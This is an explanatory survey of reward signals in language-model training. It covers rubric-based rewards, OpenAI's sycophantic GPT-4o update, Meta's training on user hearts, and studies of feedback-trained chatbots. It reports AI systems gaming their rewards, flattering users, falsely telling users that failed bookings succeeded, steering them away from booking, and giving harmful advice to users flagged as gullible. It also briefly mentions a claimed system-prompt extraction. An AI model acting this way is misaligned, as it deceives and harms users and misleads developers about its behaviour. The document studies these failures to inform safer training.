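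Moskovitz and colleagues report that the method prevented overoptimisation and improved the results. However, they judged quality by averaging other automatic measures of text rather than by asking people, and they studied only one small model on one kind of task. The method also needs some reliable judgement of quality to find the targets. The researchers first found the targets by training several models to the end, then developed a version that checks quality periodically and adjusts the targets during a single run. Without such checks, the weights adapt but the targets stay fixed, even if people's wishes change.

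*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model, estimating the proxy point several times and using the most conservative estimate.

### A separate scorer for each principle

Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, tested whether several narrow standards are easier to learn than one general standard. He had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers on twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, and trained a separate scorer for each principle. For comparison, he trained a single scorer on choices GPT-3.5-Turbo made using a broader set of principles.

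The combined scorers predicted human preferences better than the single one. A combination built on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single scorer built on Llama-2-7b, a model with about 20 times as many parameters. Human raters also preferred, by a large margin, a Llama-2-7b chatbot trained with separate scorers to one trained with a single scorer. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the chatbots, the advantage was smaller for larger ones. Accuracy fell as Williams removed principles, starting with the lowest-weighted ones.

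He tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score and the median, and could not tell their results apart. This is surprising because the rules differ in theory. Perhaps it happened because several of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, so most rules would have ranked ordinary pairs of answers in the same order. The choice of rule might matter more under stronger optimisation, which produces more answers that score very well on one principle and badly on another.

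Williams chose the weights for the sum by fitting them to human preference data. Only the scorer that penalised sycophancy got a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answers. A single scorer trained on those choices would have learned to reward flattery without anyone noticing. With separate scorers, a developer can see the negative weight and change it without collecting new data. Williams found that changing it slightly lowered the match with the human choices, but he thought it might still bring the chatbot closer to what people really want.

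### Checklists as rewards

By 2026 many developers were using rubrics, which are lists of criteria written separately for each question. A person or a language model writes and weights the criteria, and another language model, the grader, marks each one as met or not. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, with credit for avoiding any listed faults. This lets developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where software can't simply check the final answer.

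Guides to writing rubrics try to make the grader's job easier. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes instructions that each criterion check one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information the grader needs. For example, a criterion should ask whether the answer names Ottawa as Canada's capital, not just whether it names the capital. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests testing whether a criterion is redundant by removing it. The criterion is redundant if removing it changes only how the points are divided.

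Even scores on different criteria tend to be correlated. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) graded 210 attempts on five criteria and concluded that the criteria probably measured only two or three underlying qualities. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a single estimate of an answer's quality explained between 73 and 85 per cent of the dependence between verdicts on different criteria. Some of this correlation is harmless, since good answers tend to be good in several ways, and it differs from the shared errors of a panel of judges. But a rubric with twenty criteria may still provide far fewer than twenty separate pieces of information.

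Weighted sums also bring back the familiar problem of a worse answer scoring higher, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. Suppose a user asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six background facts. An answer that only says to call an ambulance scores 5/11, or 0.45, while one that covers all six facts but never mentions an ambulance scores 6/11, or 0.55. One alternative is to award points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. If the ambulance and four of the facts form one group, the second answer drops to 2/11, or 0.18. But the first answer now scores zero, so the choice of groups matters as much as the choice of weights.

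### Answers that meet the criteria and get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons why a rising rubric score can mislead. The grader may wrongly mark criteria as met, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the results with three more capable models from different companies, none of which was used in training.

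At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met and calculated the weighted share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things not stated in the answer, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

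On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Developers could not have told from the weak grader's own scores when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood stopped improving at about the time the checkers' scores peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to end training without using a panel.

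A stronger grader didn't solve the second problem. After a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the three checkers preferred it to the original model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

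The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent went to checks for errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The household robot similarly neglected chores that were missing from its objective.

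Some caution is needed because the checkers were language models, which may share biases, such as a preference for short answers. The researchers also trained each version only once, and their analysis of the rubrics shows only a correlation. The decline in overall quality was less than half as large with the strong grader as with the weak one. But even in the best case, on science questions, the trained model's answers won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without the rubric.

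### Changing the rubric

Several projects now alter rubrics to make them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers on a different random selection of criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score less reliably. But the long-run target stays much the same. An answer that meets 12 of 20 equally weighted criteria scores 60 per cent on the full list and averages 60 per cent over random halves of it. Random selection also doesn't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

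*RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training begins. This can remove weaknesses that its tests reveal, but the model may find others later. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training, using the model's mistakes to rewrite criteria and reweight groups of criteria. It also gives explicit credit for supporting claims with evidence. The revisions preserve what the original rubric was meant to require, so developers still need another way to find out when users want something the rubric does not cover.

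## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Developers can find out what a rubric misses by asking the people who use the model. ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward signal when it updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

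The most detailed account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one updated model. The April update included changes to the use of feedback, memory and more recent data.

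OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The account includes no weights for the signals and no results from removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

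The ratings may not have been entirely new either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days earlier, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as already in use. According to an extract on ziyunli's blog from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), GPT-4o had also learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

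OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained. When one of them mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

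The original system prompt may have been part of the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it, and that it included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI employee who also pointed to the system prompt. The May account doesn't list the prompt among the causes.

### How an extra signal can make answers worse

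Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a weak business plan is ready for investors. The main scorer gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. These figures are only illustrative. If the ratings have weight w and the main scorer has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The two answers get the same total score when w is one third, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above that. The main scorer still rates the honest answer higher by the same margin, but its score now has less weight in the total.

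Flattering answers can become more common even before their total score exceeds that of honest ones. In theory, training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over an honest one by e^(D/β), where D is the flattering answer's total score minus the honest answer's. The last column of the table assumes that the starting model gives each answer half the time and that β is 0.05.

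| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 17% |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 88% |

With the same numbers, two changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose engineers give user ratings a weight of 0.2, and the honest answer still wins. They then replace the ratings with a different signal at the same weight. It also scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, so the honest answer wins again. If the update includes both signals, the main scorer's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

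Under Holmström's informativeness principle, OpenAI had good reason to use the ratings. As the company points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a rating also reflects whether users heard what they hoped to hear, so adding ratings to the reward also encourages the model to tell them that. Staff could instead read a sample of the replies that users marked down and work out what was wrong with them. This would use the information without directly rewarding flattery.

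### The decision to launch

OpenAI also had several chances to catch the problem before release. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

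The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. It seemed too prone to prolonging conversations, and it praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says that some of its testers noticed something slightly wrong but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the team's warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

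| Check | Result | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability, usefulness and personality | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| Safety tests | HH was among the highest scorers | Could block a launch, but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Tests for made-up facts and deception | OpenAI gives no result | Mostly tracked progress |
| Tests for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process | None |
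| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI overruled them |
| A/B test | Users liked the update | Decided the matter |

OpenAI had plenty of signals, and one of them, its testers' impressions, indicated the problem. But the testers could only advise, and OpenAI decided that their impressions didn't outweigh good metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

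The favourable A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because users tend to like flattery. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that testers object to 80 per cent of sycophantic updates and 20 per cent of the rest. An objection then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10 to 31 per cent. If users favour 90 per cent of sycophantic updates and 70 per cent of the others, a favourable A/B result raises it further, to 36 per cent. On these assumptions, OpenAI should have been slightly more worried after seeing that users liked HH. Most updates that drew objections would still be fine, but the company could have delayed this one for a few weeks while it built a test for sycophancy.

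Return visits didn't help either. Bing's engineers had preferred them to query counts because satisfied users come back, and by April 2025 OpenAI also treated them as an important measure. Search engine users can usually tell whether they have found what they were looking for, but someone whose business plan gets undeserved praise may not find out for months, and may return the next day for more praise.

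### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so even on the basis of testers' impressions and even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and check more widely whether models follow the Model Spec
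- improve its existing tests and A/B experiments
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let some users volunteer to try certain updates early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI introduced sycophancy tests after the April update. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), it scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. In October, OpenAI introduced further tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

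OpenAI therefore dealt with the effects of one reward signal by adding another. The new signal seems to have reduced the behaviour it measured. A critical review, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, acknowledges that less blatant flattery is a large improvement but raises the concern that penalising particular behaviour will eventually teach models to hide it better. The system card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would stop a launch, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept its main promise.

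The rollback was only a partial remedy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, its version from late March, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases extend well beyond the few days when HH was in use, and it is hard to know how many would have happened without the chatbot.

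OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI had some reason to be careful with such a goal. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

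In December Altman declared a "code red". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports he asked for "better use of user signals". The phrase doesn't show that OpenAI repeated its mistake, since "better" could mean correcting for users' liking for flattery. But eight months after users' reactions had misled it, the company was again looking to them for improvement.

### Why approval is a biased signal

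HH differed from earlier versions in many ways, so OpenAI's experience doesn't establish that people in general prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. Across several kinds of request for advice, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did.

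One set of requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. One poster had left litter in a park that had no bins. According to KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, models replied, for example, that it was reasonable to leave the rubbish on a tree's branches.

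The 51 per cent figure alone can't show whether the models were flattering people or judging poorly. In an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to choose between two verdicts. Every author in the set was at fault, so a model choosing at random would have sided with about half of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of actions in a separate set that included deception and illegal conduct. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, so the problem was older than the April update.

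The experiments on people are more informative about ratings. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales, apart from trust, which had a slightly different scale. Compared with those who had talked to the disapproving chatbot, those who had talked to the approving one

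- felt more in the right, by about 25 per cent
- were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour
- rated the replies about 9 per cent higher in quality
- trusted the chatbot 8 to 9 per cent more
- were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

Two further experiments with imagined conflicts gave similar results. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approving ones. Many participants described the approving chatbot as objective or fair. If people mistake flattery for an honest assessment, asking them to rate honesty won't remove the bias.

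The study had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them. The study also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States.

The preference for flattery was also fairly small. Flattering responses were rated 0.46 points higher in quality on the seven-point scale, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 in the business plan example. With a gap of 0.08 and the same main scorer, flattery would score higher overall only if ratings had more than about 72 per cent of the weight. But the main scorer may favour honesty by less than 0.2, particularly if it was also trained on people's choices. If it favours honesty by only 0.05, the threshold falls to 39 per cent.

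### The case for trusting users' ratings

A company that discounts what users like puts its own judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, decides what counts as sycophancy in its tests and has a product to sell. Users can also have good reasons for wanting encouragement. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had already admitted after the April incident that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and it later let people choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

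It is also unclear how agreeable a chatbot should be. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng questioned how Cheng and colleagues had interpreted their findings. Meng still regards sycophancy as "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict, and they leave open whether a close friend would be more supportive or more frank.

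Some of the conflict between kindness and honesty may be avoidable. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth separately from whether it took the person's side. Warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. This suggests that a company could offer a friendly chatbot that doesn't always take people's side.

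People in the A/B test liked HH, but others complained loudly once everyone had it, and OpenAI acted on the complaints within a weekend, so the company didn't simply overrule its users, either. The people who complained may not have been typical, but they could compare replies in public and see that ChatGPT praised almost any idea. Someone who saw only their own conversation could easily have taken the praise as sincere.

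Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy. A company could test this by telling half of its raters how often the model agrees with everyone, then comparing their ratings with the other half's. If the informed raters gave flattering replies lower marks, the company could use its users' own judgement as the basis for correcting for flattery. Telling people only that an AI wrote the reply probably wouldn't be enough, because in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments this made people trust the reply less but did not reduce its effect on how right they felt.

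## Meta's chatbots trained on users' reactions

Meta has published far more detail about an experiment with users' reactions than OpenAI gave about its April update. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much users' reactions counted in training, then tested them on real users.

### Predicting hearts

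People who use Meta AI, the company's chatbot, can press on a reply and add a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. They tested the link to satisfaction by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After controlling for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher that day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, while the same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5 per cent higher odds. But someone who already likes chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer, so a chatbot that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

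Users give hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of replies, so the researchers built a training set of a million replies in which one in ten had a heart. Each example included the reply, the message it answered and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The researchers trained a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. They treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, although users leave most good replies unmarked.

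The predictor scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also had ten chatbot versions answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. None of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation shows how well the predictor worked before anyone optimised against it.

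It was already known to be poor at telling factual replies from false ones and to sometimes give appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on a separate safety scorer.

### Three weights on the same signal

The main training used a larger Llama model and three scorers, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Paid annotators had supplied the comparisons used to train the first two. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with the usual KL penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

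| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the heart predictor | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose along with the predictor's score, so the predictor remained a fair guide to hearts even when training optimized for its score. The size of the rise is less certain because hearts are rare. A million prompts would yield about 1,000 hearts at the original rate, 1,097 at the middle weight and 1,280 at the highest. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase at the middle weight runs from less than 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent,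 and one user can leave many hearts.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 per cent and 16 per cent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores matter. The helpfulness scorer uses the same choice formula as Gölz and colleagues' model, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in scores. An answer that leads by 0.07 would win about 52 per cent of comparisons, and one that leads by 0.25 about 56 per cent. The loss is therefore real but modest, since annotators would be expected to prefer the original model's answers to the highest-weight version's about 56 times in 100.

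Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A warmer tone may reduce accuracy somewhat. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. Han and colleagues do not report testing their three versions for factual accuracy.

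### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they finish a chat. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The predictor picked up this pattern, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the highest-weight version said goodbye each time. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart. A pleasant conversation tends to lead to both a goodbye and a heart, but adding a goodbye doesn't make the conversation pleasant.

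The goodbyes can explain very little of the increase in hearts. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent adds only about 2 per cent to the total number of hearts. The other 26 percentage points must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone and friendly endings that don't use the word. A developer who banned "bye" would remove the most obvious sign of the change but leave most of it in place.

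A lower weight made the reward hacking milder and harder to notice. Han and colleagues saw it clearly only at the highest weight, but the middle version already used "bye" almost three times as often as the original, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The helpfulness and safety scorers did not prevent any of this. One reason may be that the researchers gave each scorer its own set of prompts. The helpfulness scorer scored answers to instructions and reasoning problems, and the safety scorer scored answers to hostile requests. A needless goodbye in an ordinary chat may therefore have been scored only on how likely the user was to react with a heart.

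The researchers suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that training rewards hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it otherwise. They have not tested the idea, which resembles the constrained training of Moskovitz and colleagues. The helpfulness scorer would have to score the same replies as the heart predictor. The constraint would also do little to reduce excessive cheerfulness if annotators like it too.

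### Four biases in chat reactions

A second group at Meta tried a wider range of signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained predictors for five kinds of user behaviour: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It concluded that such predictors were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because four biases made them easy to exploit.

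The first is delayed feedback. Suppose someone asks for a birthday message, the chatbot asks who it is for, and the user then gives the finished message a thumbs-up. The question made the good answer possible, but only the answer is credited. A predictor trained on many such chats will score long answers above clarifying questions.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes. The heart predictor had the same bias, and Nie and colleagues link this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

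Ratings also differ between uses of the chatbot for reasons that have little to do with quality. Suppose romantic role-play and image requests receive equally many ratings, but 90 per cent are positive for role-play and only 50 per cent for image requests. A predictor based only on the type of use, with ties settled by coin toss, would rank a random thumbs-up reply above a random thumbs-down reply 74 per cent of the time. Hearts also cluster in certain kinds of conversation, so the 85 per cent for Meta AI's heart predictor may partly reflect this kind of shortcut.

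The last bias is carry-over from earlier turns. A user who loved the chatbot's previous joke may give a heart to the dull reply that follows. The predictor can then predict reactions accurately by relying mostly on signs of a happy user earlier in the chat, rather than on the reply it is supposed to rate.

An earlier test by Han and colleagues seems more reassuring. They took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair and trained a scorer on whether annotators had chosen it. This scorer was only 3 per cent less accurate at comparing answers than one trained on the full pairs. But the annotators had judged each answer on request. The test therefore shows that a scorer can learn from separate yes-or-no labels, but it does not show what happens when users decide when to react.

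### Ranking candidates instead of chasing the score

The team behind the AI characters also saw the effects of too much optimisation in version 12. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated it above its predecessor in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 per cent. In the A/B test, the share of people using the characters hardly changed, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. The replies also contained many more emojis. Afterwards the team treated any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

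Meta kept two of the five predictors, those estimating whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation, and used them only to help rank candidate replies. For each user message, a model wrote several replies. A reward model based mainly on annotators' comparisons scored them, and the two predictions served as additional scores. If the best reply scored high enough, it was added to the training data, and the next version of the model was trained to imitate it.

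Users' reactions therefore still affect training, but less strongly, because the team uses them only to help choose among a few replies that a model has already written, and builds a new set for each version. Ranking isn't safe in itself, though. Han and colleagues also selected the best of four answers, but they repeated this for about 10,000 steps while the model changed, which gave it time to drift towards writing goodbyes.

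Ranking has another advantage that the paper doesn't mention. All the candidates answer the same message in the same conversation, so the type of use and the user's earlier mood can't by themselves favour one candidate over another. Ranking doesn't remove the preference for long answers over questions or the preference for a friendly ending.

The team released eight versions publicly, and seven of them increased engagement in seven-day tests. These results reflect the whole development process, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking. They also can't show whether people regretted the extra time.

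Improving the reward model can't remove every unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying them from earlier messages in the training conversations. The team had to clean up the prompts as well as change the scoring.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

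Meta's figures are averages over all users, and an average can hide serious harm to a few. A chatbot often has information about the user who will rate it, from the conversation or stored memories, but it usually has none about a paid annotator. When trained on users' ratings, it can therefore learn to treat people differently.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. One language model played the chatbot, and another rated its replies on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process. The chatbot had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting.

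When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds. In therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, its booking tool always failed and users could not see the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Notes in the chatbot's memory described these users as gullible or overdependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while acting appropriately with almost everyone else.

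An example shows how such a small group can matter. Suppose bad advice raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. Bad advice then raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 5/8. Without any information about the user, that chance is 2 per cent, so bad advice lowers the expected rating. But suppose 90 per cent of susceptible users have a note that they trust the chatbot completely, and only 0.1 per cent of other users do. A user with that note has about a 95 per cent chance of being susceptible, so bad advice raises the expected rating. If 10 per cent of other users have the note, the chance is only 16 per cent, and bad advice lowers the expected rating.

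The danger depends on how well the available clues separate susceptible users from others. The notes in the main experiment were unusually clear, but Williams and colleagues also tried other clues, with half the users susceptible. When the notes differed only in whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue, the chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster. When both groups started with identical information, the chatbot had to identify the susceptible users during the conversation. It was worse at telling the groups apart, and behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others. As a result, more people who would never have rewarded bad advice received it.

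### Safeguards that sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the chatbot scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured. The version that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same on these tests as the original model.

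They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could still learn harmful habits from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

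The filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel given the weather. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this made little difference. Users would soon have discovered a false booking, but those talked out of a trip may never realise why.

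These experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice, the booking tool failed every time, and in one setting users who followed harmful advice then had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. They didn't repeat the training on real users because of cost and ethical problems. Their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give such ratings, and they found similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

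### Evidence from real users

Later data suggest that some real users approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

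Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. For most conversations, though, Sharma and colleagues could observe only the potential for harm, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. Some users may also sincerely want to be told what to do. The study shows that a company using these thumbs-up as a reward would, on average, favour conversations with more potential for harm, though it doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour.

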